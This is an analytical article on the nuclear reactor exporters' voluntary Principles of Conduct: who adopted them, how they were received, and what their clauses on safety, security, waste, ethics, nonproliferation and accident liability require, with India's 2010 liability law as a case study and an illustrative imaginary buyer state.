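|---|---|---|---|
| Areva | France | Yes | Yes |
| ATMEA, owned by Areva and Mitsubishi | France and Japan | Not separately | Yes |
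| Atomstroyexport | Russia | Yes | Yes |
| Atomic Energy of Canada Limited | Canada | Yes | Yes, through its successor, Candu Energy |
| China National Nuclear Corporation | China | Yes | No |
| Doosan Heavy Industries | South Korea | Yes | No |
| GE Hitachi Nuclear Energy | United States | Yes | Yes |
| Hitachi-GE Nuclear Energy | Japan | Yes | Yes |
| Korea Electric Power Company | South Korea | Yes | Yes |
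| Mitsubishi Heavy Industries | Japan | Yes | Yes |
| Toshiba | Japan | Yes | Yes |
| Westinghouse | United States | Yes | Yes |

Nine of the eleven companies in the talks adopted the Principles. The tenth name listed is ATMEA, which Carnegie probably left out of its total because it is a joint venture between two of the nine. In the press, Eco-Business also counted nine but included ATMEA and omitted GE Hitachi, while Lynch (2011), in *Nuclear Power Companies Adopt 'Landmark' Code of Conduct*, counted ten.

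The nine companies that adopted the Principles formed seven rival groups, if the partnerships of General Electric with Hitachi and of Toshiba with Westinghouse each count as one. Agreement is easier among so few competitors, which helps explain why Carnegie could bring almost the whole industry together.

Perkovich and Radzinsky say that all but one of the original participants adopted the final text, but the project's history shows that two did not. They presumably meant CNNC, which AFP reported had joined the early talks but not adopted the code. They may not have counted Doosan because it made heavy components and did not sell whole plants abroad.

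CNNC does not appear to have explained its decision publicly. Eco-Business reported in September 2011 that Chinese companies were expected to sign shortly, but when Carnegie suspended the project in 2016, its list of adopters still included no Chinese company. World Nuclear News claimed that the adopters included all current exporters, but CNNC had already supplied reactors to Pakistan. A buyer that found the Principles too demanding could ask a Chinese vendor for an offer. The adopters still dominated the market in 2011, so this was more a future problem than an immediate threat to the code.

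### The reception in 2011

Several senior officials endorsed the Principles, including Daniel Poneman, the US deputy energy secretary; André-Claude Lacoste, the head of France's nuclear regulator; and Cheol Ho Yun, president of the Korea Institute of Nuclear Safety. The World Association of Nuclear Operators and some prominent financiers also supported them. The three officials were from countries whose vendors had adopted the Principles, and their statements did not commit their governments to anything. Still, their support suggests that Carnegie had overcome the fear that regulators would see the code as a rival to their own rules.

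The nuclear industry was pleased. According to World Nuclear News, John Ritch, head of the World Nuclear Association, said his organisation especially appreciated Carnegie's "implicit recognition" that nuclear power was an invaluable clean technology and that the question was how to spread it, not whether to. His claim went further than Carnegie's official neutrality, but the preamble to the Principles gave it some support by describing the responsible use of nuclear technology as vital to meeting the world's energy needs and addressing climate change.

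Opponents of nuclear power drew a similar conclusion about Carnegie and objected to it. Nuclear Monitor's *Carnegie endowment as PR-firm for nuclear industry*, published by the anti-nuclear group WISE, quoted the same passage of the preamble. It argued that the companies had promised little more than to obey existing laws and export guidelines, and that even this promise was not binding. It also raised the possibility that the Principles were a first step away from treaties and national laws towards self-regulation.

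The first criticism overlooks the parts of the Principles that went beyond export law, such as the conditions on waste and compensation for accidents. The fear that self-regulation would replace the law was reasonable given other industries' experience, but the organisers had shared it, and in 2011 no government had relaxed its rules because of the code. Nuclear Monitor made a stronger point, that the companies had promised only a good-faith effort. At the launch, outsiders could not find out whether a vendor was making one.

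Newspapers and trade publications in North America, Europe and Asia covered the announcement. 3BL Media's *New Voluntary Code for Nuclear Reactor Exports* (2011) observed that the Principles had nevertheless received little media attention, but considered them significant for their detail and breadth.

JAEA gave a more measured assessment than either the industry or its opponents. It found little new in the content, most of which came from existing treaties, standards and good practice. Perkovich and Radzinsky likewise describe the Principles as a collection of existing best practices. But JAEA considered it significant that companies with a large share of the world market had agreed on common rules, and had thereby accepted that selling a reactor carries some responsibility for what happens afterwards.

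JAEA also pointed out that the Principles asked vendors to design reactors with security and safeguards in mind, but there were no international guidelines for doing this, so each company would have to decide for itself how far to go. The agency wanted more specific agreement on those requirements and hoped that companies that enrich uranium or make nuclear fuel would adopt similar rules.

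## What the Principles ask on safety, security, waste and ethics

### A promise without legal force

A vendor that adopts the Principles takes on no legal duty. If it ignores a clause, it has broken its word, but a buyer or a neighbour of the plant cannot sue it under the Principles. The preamble to the *Nuclear Power Plant and Reactor Exporters' Principles of Conduct*, in the version in force from January 2015, calls them voluntary and commits adopters only to "good faith efforts". Hitachi-GE, Toshiba and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries described them to Japan's Atomic Energy Commission as a gentlemen's agreement. On a page the Japan Atomic Industrial Forum posted in 2020, the Japanese vendors committed themselves to "sincerely endeavoring to observe" the six chapters.

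Adopters were expected to write the Principles into their internal rules. The three Japanese companies said this involved a public pledge, a company policy with procedures, clear responsibility within the firm, staff training, and an update whenever the text changed. According to JAIF, each vendor chose its own methods. The document's length and technical detail made this work harder. Perkovich and Radzinsky, in their article for the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, report that participants at a July 2012 meeting considered the detail confusing for staff without technical training but also a strength.

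Some of the promises can become binding through a contract. Under Clause 1.7, the vendor and the customer should settle in their contract who is responsible for each safety task. The customer can then enforce those terms like any others. Perkovich and Radzinsky describe the Principles as a checklist for vendors and a reference point for customers judging them. A customer who knows the text can therefore ask for more than the vendor first offers.

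### Four strengths of obligation

JAEA divided the clauses into conditions the buyer should meet and commitments about the vendor's own conduct. Readers can divide them more finely by their verbs, because a vendor promises much more about its own work than about the customer state.

| Typical wording | Clauses in Principles 1, 2, 3 and 6 | What the vendor does |
|---|---|---|
| "expect" | 1.1 | Expects the customer state to belong to the Convention on Nuclear Safety, or to have said it will join before the plant runs |
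| "reasonable judgment" | 1.2–1.4, 2.5–2.8, 3.1–3.2 | Decides for itself, before signing, whether the customer state meets a condition or, in most cases, will meet it later |
| "commit to", "will", "seek to", "undertake to" | 1.5–1.10, 2.1–2.4, 3.3–3.6, 6.1–6.9 | Follows rules for its own designs, contracts and behaviour |
| "may provide", "as specifically agreed" | 1.11, 2.9–2.12, 3.7–3.9 | Gives advice and information under a separate agreement |

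Of the 41 numbered clauses in these four chapters, 23 concern the vendor's own conduct, eight concern optional help, and only ten set conditions on the customer state. Those ten matter most for the gap in the export rules because they are the ones that could lead a vendor to turn down or delay an order.

The word "expect" in clause 1.1 sounds weaker than "will have made a reasonable judgment", but the clause leaves less to opinion. Whether a state belongs to the convention, or has announced an intention to join, is a matter of fact, unlike whether a regulator is good enough.

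The conditions also differ in when the customer state must meet them. Only the clause on the choice of site (1.4) must be satisfied by the time the vendor signs. The state has until the plant starts running to join the convention and have the industrial base in place (1.1 and 1.3). The regulator and the safety law (1.2) need only be "under development", with no completion date. The conditions on security and waste may follow in a "timely" way, which the text does not define.

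The vendor applies all ten tests before it signs. These four chapters contain no instruction to slow down, suspend work or withdraw if the customer state later breaks its promises.

### Safety

Under clause 1.2 of Principle 1, the vendor judges whether the customer state has the laws, regulator and other organisations that a safe programme needs, or is developing them in line with an IAEA standard. The customer state supplies the evidence, which may be an outside review, such as one organised by the IAEA, or a self-assessment. A government that wants a reactor has a motive to assess itself favourably. A vendor can comply by accepting that self-assessment, but one that insists on an outside review applies a much stricter test.

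Clause 1.3 covers the industry needed to keep a plant running safely for decades, including, according to a footnote, a power grid able to supply the plant reliably. The plant needs this supply because reactor fuel must still be cooled after a shutdown, and the pumps normally run on grid power. Clause 1.4 requires the customer state to have considered severe accidents and other countries' operating experience when choosing the site.

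The commitments about the plant itself range from vague to fairly exact. In clause 1.5.1, vendors promise "consistent, high safety standards" that reflect their own safety goals, so each vendor sets the standard by which others would judge it. Under the firmer clause 1.5.4, the design must follow the IAEA's safety requirements for nuclear plants, give "due consideration" to its more detailed guides, and meet the customer state's own rules. If a new regulator has written few rules, the IAEA's requirements become the effective minimum. Since those requirements are not binding, the vendors promised more here than they had to under international law.

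Clause 1.5.3 calls for proven technology, but a vendor may prove it by tests or analysis instead of operating experience, as long as it does so before the plant starts up. Vendors can therefore sell first-of-a-kind reactors. Other clauses cover the quality of components and suppliers, equipment for managing severe accidents, and site-specific hazards such as earthquakes or floods.

The Principles list practical matters for the contract to address, such as competent construction management, qualified subcontractors, training for the customer's staff and written emergency procedures. Under Clause 1.7.1, the most useful of these provisions, the safety analysis should be at least as rigorous as the vendor would provide for a plant in its own country. A customer's regulator could ask for the documents from a similar plant in the vendor's country and compare them. However, the clause applies to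 the analysis and documentation, so it does not guarantee that the exported plant will have every safety feature of the domestic one. The parties also only "should seek to address" this matter, so they can follow the Principles by trying, even if they fail.

Vendors keep some responsibility for plants they have sold. They agree to help identify safety improvements (1.8) and to build the essential ones into later plants (1.9). Vendors add these improvements to an existing plant only if its operator asks and the two sides reach a separate agreement (1.10). Before a new plant starts, the vendor must tell the customer about the benefits of a review by the IAEA and the World Association of Nuclear Operators, but it does not have to require the review.

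### Physical and cyber security

Principle 2 relies on the design basis threat, which is the attack that the customer state decides its plants must be able to withstand. This might involve a certain number of armed intruders with explosives, help from an employee, or a cyberattack on the control systems. The state makes this decision because it knows its own enemies and will provide the police or soldiers who respond. The vendor then works with the customer to account for that threat in the design (2.3) and considers the damage such an attack could do (2.4).

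Under clause 2.5, the vendor must judge that the state has provided, or will provide in time, enough information about the threat to complete the design. A state that delays its threat analysis holds up the vendor's engineers, so the vendor has a commercial reason to press the state to finish it. Few of the other conditions on the customer state affect the vendor's schedule in this way.

The remaining conditions concern treaties and law. The customer state should have joined, or intend to join, the convention on the physical protection of nuclear material and its 2005 amendment (2.6). It should have "participated in" the UN convention on nuclear terrorism (2.7), a looser phrase that could cover a state which has signed but not ratified it. It should also have security laws that assign responsibilities, provide for an armed response suited to the threat, and take the population's interests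 into account (2.8).

Clause 2.6 was awkward for American vendors because they had promised to look for a commitment from their customers that the US government had not yet made. The necessary legislation had stalled in the Senate, as Perkovich and Radzinsky noted in 2012. A buyer could fairly have pointed this out, but the condition was still sensible because a new nuclear state needs the stronger protection whether or not the United States has made the same commitment.

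Security measures can interfere with safety. A door that delays an attacker may also delay a fire crew, so clause 2.2 requires vendors to make safety and security measures compatible. Clause 2.11 provides for help in setting up a single body to oversee both. JAEA linked these clauses to a wider change in thinking after Fukushima. Terrorists could cause the same loss of power that the tsunami had caused, and both Japan and South Korea were planning to put safety and security under one regulator. Clause 2.1 calls only for "comprehensive" provisions, so each vendor still decides how much security to design in. The 2015 text cites an IAEA security document, but only as an example of the legal framework a state should have.

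If the customer asks, the vendor "may" offer help with the selection, training and testing of guards, limits on their use of force, regular tests of the response, and joint exercises with the police. Leaving this optional is understandable, since few governments would want a foreign company to have a say in how their security forces work. It also lets a vendor sell a plant to a state with badly trained guards without having offered to help, provided the vendor reasonably judged that the state would set up an adequate system.

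### Spent fuel and waste

Under clause 3.1, the vendor judges whether the customer state has, or will have in a timely manner, laws or a regulatory framework containing "a credible national strategy and/or a plan" for waste. The strategy or plan must cover storing or recycling spent fuel, dismantling closed plants, and disposing of all radioactive waste.

The clause calls only for a plan. In January 2015 no country had opened a permanent repository for spent fuel from power reactors, so requiring one would have ruled out every buyer, including the vendors' own countries. How strict the clause is therefore depends on what a vendor regards as credible. A state might propose to store its fuel for decades and choose a disposal site later, which is roughly what many experienced nuclear countries were doing. But those countries usually had a regulator and an established industry to look after the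 fuel in the meantime, and a newcomer might have neither.

Under Clause 3.2, the customer state does not have to join the joint convention on spent fuel and radioactive waste if it has "otherwise applied the principles" of the convention or is expected to do so. A vendor can therefore accept a state that reports to no other government on how it manages its waste.

The commitments about the vendor's own work are mild. Vendors "will seek to" design plants that produce less waste, have safe storage for spent fuel on site, and are easier to dismantle (3.3 to 3.5). They will also seek to address the customer's waste management in the contract (3.6). No clause calls for the vendor to take spent fuel back, though that might solve the problem for a small country better than any plan. Under clauses 3.7 to 3.9, vendors "will undertake, as specifically agreed," to provide help that includes advice on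 long-term waste management and on a precautionary approach to the environment. This wording is slightly stronger than the "may" in the chapters on safety and security, but the help still depends on an agreement.

### Ethics

All nine clauses of Principle 6 concern the vendor's own behavior. They set no conditions on the customer state, so a vendor does not have to consider whether a government is corrupt, jails its critics or bans trade unions before selling it a reactor.

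The clause on bribery (6.6) is the most concrete. The vendor must have internal programmes to discourage corruption and conflicts of interest and to encourage compliance with anticorruption laws, including those that implement the United Nations and OECD conventions on bribery. It must also seek a matching commitment from the customer. The temptation to bribe is considerable, because a reactor contract is worth billions of dollars and a few officials may decide who gets it. Where those laws apply, a company that pays a bribe already faces prosecution and embarrassment, so the clause adds little to the penalties. It is useful because it requires the company to have procedures before a problem arises and to raise the subject with the customer.

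Vendors promise to respect fundamental labour rights "through word and deed", and clause 6.7 mentions child and forced labour, discrimination, freedom of association and collective bargaining. In clause 6.8 they promise to respect human rights under the Universal Declaration, while recognising that states are responsible for protecting them. This distinction is common in corporate codes, and here it limits the vendor's obligations. The vendor must not abuse people itself, but it has not promised to intervene if the customer state clears a village to make room for the plant. Clause 6.5 does require it to cooperate with the customer in informing and consulting nearby communities about the project and its effects. The villagers could therefore have a chance to object, although the customer would still make the decision.

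The other clauses are broader. Vendors pledge to meet the "highest ethical standards" when dealing with regulators and customers (6.1), to communicate openly about the Principles (6.2), to protect workers, the public and the environment (6.3), and to take sustainable development into account (6.4).

Clause 6.9 extends the chapter to suppliers and subcontractors, whom the vendor should "encourage" to show the same respect. AREVA's purchasing department, for example, issued the January 2013 text to suppliers as a "recommendation letter". That title matched the preamble, under which vendors inform their suppliers about the Principles and "recommend" their cooperation. AREVA, which bought parts from hundreds of firms, could have made compliance a condition of its orders, as large buyers often do with quality standards.

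### What an outsider could check

Treaty membership is public, so a journalist or a rival vendor can quickly check it. Checking most of the other clauses requires private documents or knowledge of what someone at the vendor believed.

| Clause | What an outsider can find out | What usually stays private |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1, Convention on Nuclear Safety | Whether the state has joined | What it told the vendor about its intentions |
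| 1.2, law and regulator | Published laws and any published IAEA review | The state's self-assessment and how the vendor judged it |
| 1.5.1, "high safety standards" | A regulator's findings, if it publishes them | The vendor's safety goals and whether the design meets them |
| 2.5, threat analysis | Almost nothing, for good reason | The analysis and how the design deals with it |
| 2.6, physical protection treaty | Whether the state has joined | Why the vendor expected it to join |
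| 3.2, waste convention | Whether the state has joined | How a non-member applies its principles |
| 6.6, bribery | Company policies and court cases | What agents and officials received |

Even the clauses on treaties are easier to check than to enforce, because the vendor makes the promise but the public record covers only the customer state. Suppose a reactor starts up in a country that has still not joined the Convention on Nuclear Safety. An outsider can see that the country is not a member, but the vendor complied with clause 1.1 if the government had indicated, when the contract was signed, that it meant to join. To show a breach, the outsider would need evidence of what the government said years earlier, perhaps in a private letter.

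The vendors could easily have solved much of this problem by publishing a short statement with each contract, giving the evidence they had relied on for each condition. Such a statement would have revealed no prices or security secrets, but the Principles do not require one.

### An invented first-time buyer

Verania is an imaginary country that wants its first reactor. It has joined the original convention on physical protection but not the 2005 amendment, and it has signed the convention on nuclear terrorism without ratifying it. It does not belong to the Convention on Nuclear Safety, though its energy minister has written that it will join before the plant starts. A draft nuclear law would create an independent regulator. For now, a dozen radiation inspectors work inside the energy ministry, which is promoting the reactor. The grid fails several times a month, but the government has a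 funded plan to improve it.

While the vendor is marketing its reactor, it has to tell the state power company about the Principles and deal honestly with officials. It may offer Verania advice on emergency planning or guard training if Verania asks. A local businessman offers to arrange a meeting with the minister in return for two per cent of the contract. Clause 6.6 requires the vendor to have an anticorruption programme, and any serious programme would involve finding out where that money would go. The vendor does not have to ask whether Verania's government is corrupt in general.

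The vendor then judges Verania against the conditions that apply before a contract.

| Condition | Verania's position | Can the vendor sign? |
|---|---|---|
| Convention on Nuclear Safety (1.1) | The minister's letter | Yes, since the letter states an intention to join |
| Law and regulator (1.2) | A draft law and a dozen inspectors | Yes, if it judges that the work follows the IAEA standard |
| Industry and grid (1.3) | A funded plan | Yes, if the plan is credible |
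| Choice of site (1.4) | The power company chose it 15 years ago without considering severe accidents | Not until Verania has considered them |
| Threat analysis (2.5) | Not started | Yes, if it expects the results in time for the design |
| Security treaties and law (2.6–2.8) | One treaty joined, one signed, security rules in the draft law | Yes, if it expects the rest in a timely fashion |
| Waste (3.1, 3.2) | A two-page paper proposing 50 years of storage, then a repository | Yes, if it expects a credible plan with a basis in law |

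The site is the only obstacle to signing. Verania could commission a new study, and the vendor could advise on it under clause 1.11.1, but the vendor would then be judging a decision it had helped to make. The clause sets no standard for how thorough the study must be, so a vendor in a hurry might accept a consultant's report that endorses the site already chosen.

Everything else depends on how far the vendor trusts Verania. A cautious vendor would ask for an IAEA review and wait for parliament to pass the law, an approach the IAEA's *Milestones* guide would support. A more eager competitor could accept the self-assessment and sign this year. Both could claim to have judged reasonably, and no outside body would decide between them.

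A vendor that works through the conditions one by one may also underestimate the combined risk. Verania has made or implied six promises: to join the safety convention, pass the law, repair the grid, analyse the threat, complete the security treaties and adopt a waste plan. Suppose the vendor thinks each is 80 per cent likely to be kept on time and considers each judgment reasonable. If the promises are independent, the chance that Verania keeps all six on time is 0.8 to the sixth power, or about 26 per cent. The real chance would probably be higher, because a government that keeps one promise is more likely to keep the others, but it would still be below 80 per cent unless Verania was certain to keep either all six or none.

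The test excludes some sales. If parliament had rejected the nuclear law twice and the government had dropped it, a vendor could not honestly describe the regulator as under development. If the minister had refused to join the safety convention, clause 1.1 would not be met either. There is also a decent argument for accepting promises from a government that is trying. A poor country may not want to pay for a large regulator before it knows it will have a reactor, and a signed contract gives it a reason to start hiring. But the vendor has the most influence before it signs the contract.

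The vendor can keep some of that influence by writing Verania's promises into the contract. For instance, the contract might bar the vendor from pouring concrete for the reactor building until an independent regulator has licensed the work. Under Clause 1.7, the parties should assign safety tasks, but the clause does not require such a condition, and a customer with other offers may refuse it.

Lenders may ask some of the same questions. According to Japan's Atomic Energy Commission, OECD members have a moral obligation to assess a project's environmental and social effects before giving official export credit, and a 2012 revision named the Convention on Nuclear Safety and IAEA standards among the references for these assessments. For exports of major nuclear equipment with Japanese state loans or insurance, guidelines from Japan's Cabinet Office (2015) provide for a government review session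 that uses a survey sheet to check the attention paid to safety. If Verania's vendor needed such credit, somebody other than the vendor would look at the evidence. A vendor with private finance, or with a government less interested in the answers, might avoid that check.

Suppose the vendor signs and parliament then delays the law for four years. The vendor must still design to the IAEA's requirements, adapt the plant to the coast, and supervise its subcontractors. It cannot finish the security design without the threat analysis, so it presses Verania for that. It has less reason to press for the regulator, and construction may even be easier without one. By now the vendor has thousands of workers on the site, and the Principles do not require it to stop.

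Under Principle 4, Verania should have a law on compensation for accidents by the time the fuel arrives. The vendor's government still controls the nuclear exports through its licences. The last safety promises are due when the reactor starts. If Verania has not joined the Convention on Nuclear Safety by then, it has broken its promise, but the vendor has not broken clause 1.1. The vendor should tell the power company about the benefits of a pre-start-up review, but may hand over the plant even if the company declines one.

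## Nonproliferation and accident liability in the Principles

When the vendors drafted the Principles, governments already controlled nuclear exports to prevent the spread of weapons, but a country could buy a reactor without a law on compensation for accidents. Principle 5, on nonproliferation, therefore sets no condition that a customer state must meet before the vendor signs a contract, while Principle 4, on compensation, consists entirely of such a condition and includes no promise about the vendor's own conduct.

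### The five clauses of Principle 5

In the 2015 text of the *Nuclear Power Plant and Reactor Exporters' Principles of Conduct*, the chapter opens with declarations in which each vendor recognises that its government allows nuclear exports only for peaceful purposes, declares itself bound by that policy, and promises to export only as its national law permits. These declarations add little, because a vendor that broke those laws would face penalties anyway. The numbered clauses are more specific.

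Under clause 5.1, vendors pay "special attention" to proliferation-resistant designs, which make it harder to divert nuclear material unnoticed, and they take the IAEA's safeguards into account when designing a plant. Planning for safeguards costs little at that stage. An engineer might, for example, give IAEA cameras a clear view of the spent fuel pool, whereas moving a wall after construction would be expensive.

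Under clause 5.2, vendors should monitor whether the sensitive items they deliver are used only for peaceful purposes, and should meet any obligations under bilateral agreements or their own contracts. Under clause 5.3, they should seek a promise from the customer to account for nuclear material at the plant and to apply safeguards there that fit the customer's obligations to the IAEA. Both clauses concern what the vendor has sold and don't ask it to examine the rest of the country's nuclear activities.

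Clause 5.4 is the only clause in the Principles under which a vendor might warn its competitors about a particular customer. A vendor with serious proliferation concerns about something it has supplied must promptly tell its own government and, "as appropriate", the other adopters. Such warnings could be valuable because a government hiding a weapons programme can spread its orders among several companies so that no single order looks suspicious.

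But clause 5.4 covers only what the vendor has already provided. Suppose a state power company asks vendor A for shielded equipment that its reactor does not need, and A refuses. A has supplied nothing, so the clause does not require it to warn vendor B, which may get the same request a week later. Even after a sale, the words "as appropriate" let A keep quiet, and its antitrust lawyers might advise it to do so.

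Clause 5.5 deals with a customer state, or any other state, that appears to be breaking the nonproliferation rules. Appendix A gives four examples:

- A state announces that it is leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, or ends or suspends a safeguards agreement on its own.
- The IAEA finds that a state's obstruction or lack of cooperation prevents it from fully applying safeguards or verifying that no material has gone missing.
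- The IAEA finds a state in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement.
- A state tests a nuclear explosive.

A vendor that learns of such an event must consult its government and follow its instructions. The appendix refers to UN Security Council Resolution 1887 of 2009, among other texts, for possible responses. That resolution encourages exporting governments to reserve the right to demand their material and equipment back.

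If a vendor is building a reactor in a country that announces its withdrawal from the treaty, the vendor must contact its government. If the government orders it to stop work, it stops, as the law would probably have required anyway. If the government values its relations with the buyer and tells the vendor to continue, the vendor can do so and still comply with the Principles. Deferring to the government is reasonable up to a point, because governments have intelligence that companies lack and would not want a company to run its own sanctions policy. It is less reassuring when the state owns the vendor, because the government giving the instructions also profits from the sale.

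### What Principle 5 leaves out

Under Principle 5, vendors only "welcome" bilateral agreements in which their governments require customer states to control their own nuclear exports effectively and to have an Additional Protocol in force. Such a protocol gives IAEA inspectors wider access. A vendor can welcome this requirement and still sell to a country that has no protocol. Principle 5 could have used the stronger "expect" of clause 1.1, since a country's acceptance of a protocol is as easy to check as its membership of the Convention on Nuclear Safety.

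The chapter also does not call for safeguards on all of a customer state's nuclear material, though the Nuclear Suppliers Group had long made this a general condition of reactor exports.

In 2011 JAEA offered an explanation for both omissions. President George W. Bush had proposed in 2004 making the Additional Protocol a condition of nuclear supply, and the suppliers' governments had discussed the idea but not agreed on it. JAEA inferred that the wording on the protocol was weak because the question was politically delicate and still unsettled. It also inferred that the Principles did not mention full safeguards because the vendors were interested in India, which had not accepted them. It cited nobody who had taken part in the talks.

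Carnegie's *NuPoC as Corporate Responsibility* states instead that the types of power plant the vendors exported "are not sources" of proliferation, and that existing export rules already covered proliferation. It does not discuss the Additional Protocol or India.

Carnegie's reasoning can explain why the Principles omit a full-safeguards condition. The preamble commits vendors to the suppliers' guidelines, which already contain that condition, so repeating it would have made no difference for most buyers. It would have made a difference for India, which the suppliers had exempted in 2008, because a separate condition in the Principles would have cancelled that exemption for the adopting companies. TERI's *All dressed up and nowhere to go*, a commentary from an Indian think tank, noted that all the adopting companies had major stakes in India. JAEA's inference is therefore plausible, although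 it does not rule out Carnegie's explanation.

JAEA is more convincing on the Additional Protocol. Governments had not made it a condition of supply, so the vendors would have added to governments' requirements by asking for it. A company whose government opposed the condition could hardly have promised to apply it. JAIF's history of the project mentions compromises over wording, but not which passages they concerned.

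Carnegie's remark about power plants is also narrower than it sounds. A reactor produces plutonium, but a country needs a reprocessing plant to separate it from the spent fuel before using it in a weapon. An enrichment plant that makes reactor fuel can also make material for bombs. The Principles do not call for customer states to give up enrichment or reprocessing. The United Arab Emirates gave up both unilaterally, and the Carnegie Endowment later asked, in the notice for a panel discussion, whether other states should follow this "gold standard" and whether supplier states should use their bilateral agreements to set minimum standards. Principle 5 had likewise left such standards to governments.

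### Why vendors want the operator to pay

Principle 4 relies on the channelling of liability, the legal rule that only the plant's operator pays for accident damage. Three families of treaties contain this rule: the Paris Convention, the Vienna Convention and the Convention on Supplementary Compensation. In the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Nuclear Law Bulletin No. 113* (2025), the lawyer Ephraim Wittman explains how the rule works. The operator's liability is strict, so victims must prove that the accident caused their losses but not that anyone was careless. With few exceptions, they bring their claims in the country where the accident happened. The operator carries insurance, usually up to a fixed limit.

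Under ordinary liability law, victims could also sue the company that designed the reactor or made a faulty valve. A vendor might then face claims many times the price of the plant, decades after handing it over and with no control over how the operator had run it. According to an explainer on the website WebJosh, governments and companies agreed in nuclear power's early years that such claims would make the suppliers' business unviable. Channelling liability to the operator also saves insurers from covering dozens of suppliers for the same accident. The Carnegie Endowment's *Northcourt Ltd. Welcomes Principles of Conduct* (2012) reported that a nuclear underwriter, which has an interest in clear liability rules, strongly endorsed the Principles.

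The treaties do not give suppliers complete immunity. An operator that has paid the victims may recover money from a supplier if their contract provides for it, or from an individual who caused the damage on purpose. This right of recourse determines who ultimately bears the cost, but victims do not have to wait for the operator to use it.

### Three ways to satisfy Principle 4

Before signing a contract, a vendor must "independently make a reasonable judgment" that the customer state has a law providing "adequate and prompt compensation for the public", or will have one before nuclear fuel arrives. The protection must be equivalent in effect to at least one of three arrangements.

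The first is a domestic law (clause 4.1). It should make the operator strictly and exclusively liable, send all claims to a single court, set adequate limits and financial protection, and be backed by a state guarantee. It should cover injury, property, environmental damage, lost income, other economic loss and preventive measures. It should not let the state reduce payments to foreign victims merely because their own country would not compensate its citizens in the same way.

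Alternatively, the customer state may have a treaty relationship with the vendor state under the Vienna or Paris Convention as amended (4.2). Not every country can join the Paris Convention, so most newcomers would use the Vienna Convention.

The last option is the Convention on Supplementary Compensation (4.3). A country can join it without belonging to either of the older treaties if its domestic law agrees with the convention's annex. Members contribute to a common fund that can supplement the compensation available in the country of the accident.

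The deadline makes sense because a plant without fuel cannot cause a nuclear accident. It is also firmer than the condition on the safety regulator, which has no completion date. A vendor that also supplies the fuel can insist on the liability law simply by withholding delivery. Principle 4 does not require this, however, and the vendor's duty again ends with its judgment before signing.

### Victims' interests and vendors' interests

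Principle 4 arguably protects victims, first by encouraging liability laws in countries that have none. Without such a law, people who lost their homes in an accident might have to prove negligence against a foreign company with many subcontractors, or against a state enterprise with no insurance. A law that satisfied clause 4.1 would give them an insured defendant, a court and a government guarantee. The reciprocity provision also helps people across the border, whom the vendor had no commercial need to mention.

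How much victims would receive depends on the liability limit. Suppose a defective valve causes an accident in Verania, the imaginary first-time buyer, with $5 billion of damage. Verania's law makes only the operator liable, up to $400 million, and the government guarantees that sum. Victims receive eight cents per dollar of damage, fairly quickly, and the vendor pays nothing. Under a law without channelling, they could also sue the vendor. If the vendor had $2 billion in assets and they won all of it, they would receive 48 cents per dollar in total, but perhaps after ten years in court and only if they proved that the valve was defective.

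Some victims would sensibly prefer the smaller, certain payment. All of them would prefer a higher limit, but the Principles do less to secure one. Clause 4.1.1 calls for "adequate" limits consistent with international standards but gives no figure. The treaties' usual minimum is 300 million special drawing rights (the International Monetary Fund's unit of account), or a little over $400 million. A serious accident would quickly use that up.

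Clause 4.2 also suits the vendor better than the public. It calls for a treaty relationship between the customer state and the vendor state, which helps keep victims from suing the vendor in its home courts. Victims in a neighbouring country would benefit more from a treaty between the customer state and their own government, which the clause does not call for.

Principle 4 also does not restrict what a vendor may demand in its contract. Wittman, who has worked for both contractors and an operator, reports that many contractors now want the operator to cover them even for nuclear damage caused by their own gross negligence or wilful misconduct. He warns that victims could face a shortfall in compensation, because insurers have little reason to cover gross negligence and none to cover wilful misconduct. He relies largely on his own experience of negotiations, and no court has tested such a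 clause. Still, his account shows that vendors may seek more protection than the treaties give them, and nothing in the Principles discourages this.

Vendors and potential accident victims both benefit when a country with no nuclear liability law adopts a good one. Their interests differ when a country's law already compensates victims but also lets the operator recover the money from a supplier. India passed such a law a year before the vendors announced the Principles.

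### India's 2010 law

India passed the Civil Liability for Nuclear Damage Act 26 years after the Bhopal leak. In most respects it resembled the treaties. It made the operator liable regardless of fault, required insurance, and had the central government pay for damage above a limit, according to *The Sustainable Harnessing and Advancement of Nuclear Energy for Transforming India Bill*, a summary by Toppo (2025) for the Indian research organisation PRS.

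Section 17(b) was unusual because it let an operator that had compensated victims recover the money from a supplier whose defective equipment or substandard services had caused the accident, even if their contract did not provide for this. Section 46 also worried suppliers because it did not rule out other lawsuits, and lawyers disagreed about whether these could be brought against them.

JAEA judged in 2011 that India met none of the three options in Principle 4 and would have to take steps such as amending the Act. It did not think the vendors had aimed the chapter at India, but it wanted to see whether their united support for the international rules would influence the Indian government.

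Section 17(b) did not reduce victims' compensation, since the operator paid them first. All of India's power reactors belonged to a state company, so in practice the clause determined whether a foreign supplier or the Indian public would pay for the supplier's mistake. The clause may also have made accidents less likely. *Shared Liability* (Rathore 2026) argues that the prospect of paying gave suppliers an important reason to take care. That argument has some force, though a supplier can insure itself and add the premium to its price.

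### Reactor contracts under the 2010 law

India first softened the law through regulations. GlobalPost's *India finalizes nuclear supplier rules* reported that the 2011 liability rules let the operator and the supplier agree in their contract on how long the supplier would remain liable. American companies had complained that they could face claims long after finishing their work.

Russia found a commercial solution to the problem of supplier liability. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *India's Nuclear Liability Act*, Russian and Indian negotiators reached a preliminary understanding that Russia would insure each component it supplied and include the premium in the price. Russia thus seemed to accept this liability in principle, while the Indian buyer would pay for the insurance. Russia later built further reactors at Kudankulam, in southern India.

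Atomstroyexport, the Russian vendor, had adopted the Principles. If it expected India to join a suitable treaty before the fuel arrived, it could sign a contract without breaking Principle 4. But its willingness to deal under the 2010 Act weakened any pressure that a united industry might have put on India, because vendors that objected to section 17(b) knew that a competitor would sell anyway.

In 2015 the American and Indian governments tried to reassure other suppliers with an insurance pool. *Back in Play*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says the pool attracted little interest because companies worried about its cost and the remaining liability. India joined the Convention on Supplementary Compensation in 2016 but did not repeal section 17(b).

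After this step, the vendors' remaining objection was to what they themselves might have to pay. India now belonged to the convention named in clause 4.3, and Principle 4 can be met through any one of its three options. A vendor could therefore have judged that India met the condition, unless it thought the 2010 Act conflicted with the convention's annex. Victims were protected by strict liability, insurance and a government guarantee. Yet the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright's *SHANTI Act* describes suppliers' exposure under the 2010 Act as a key reason why foreign reactor companies hesitated to enter India.

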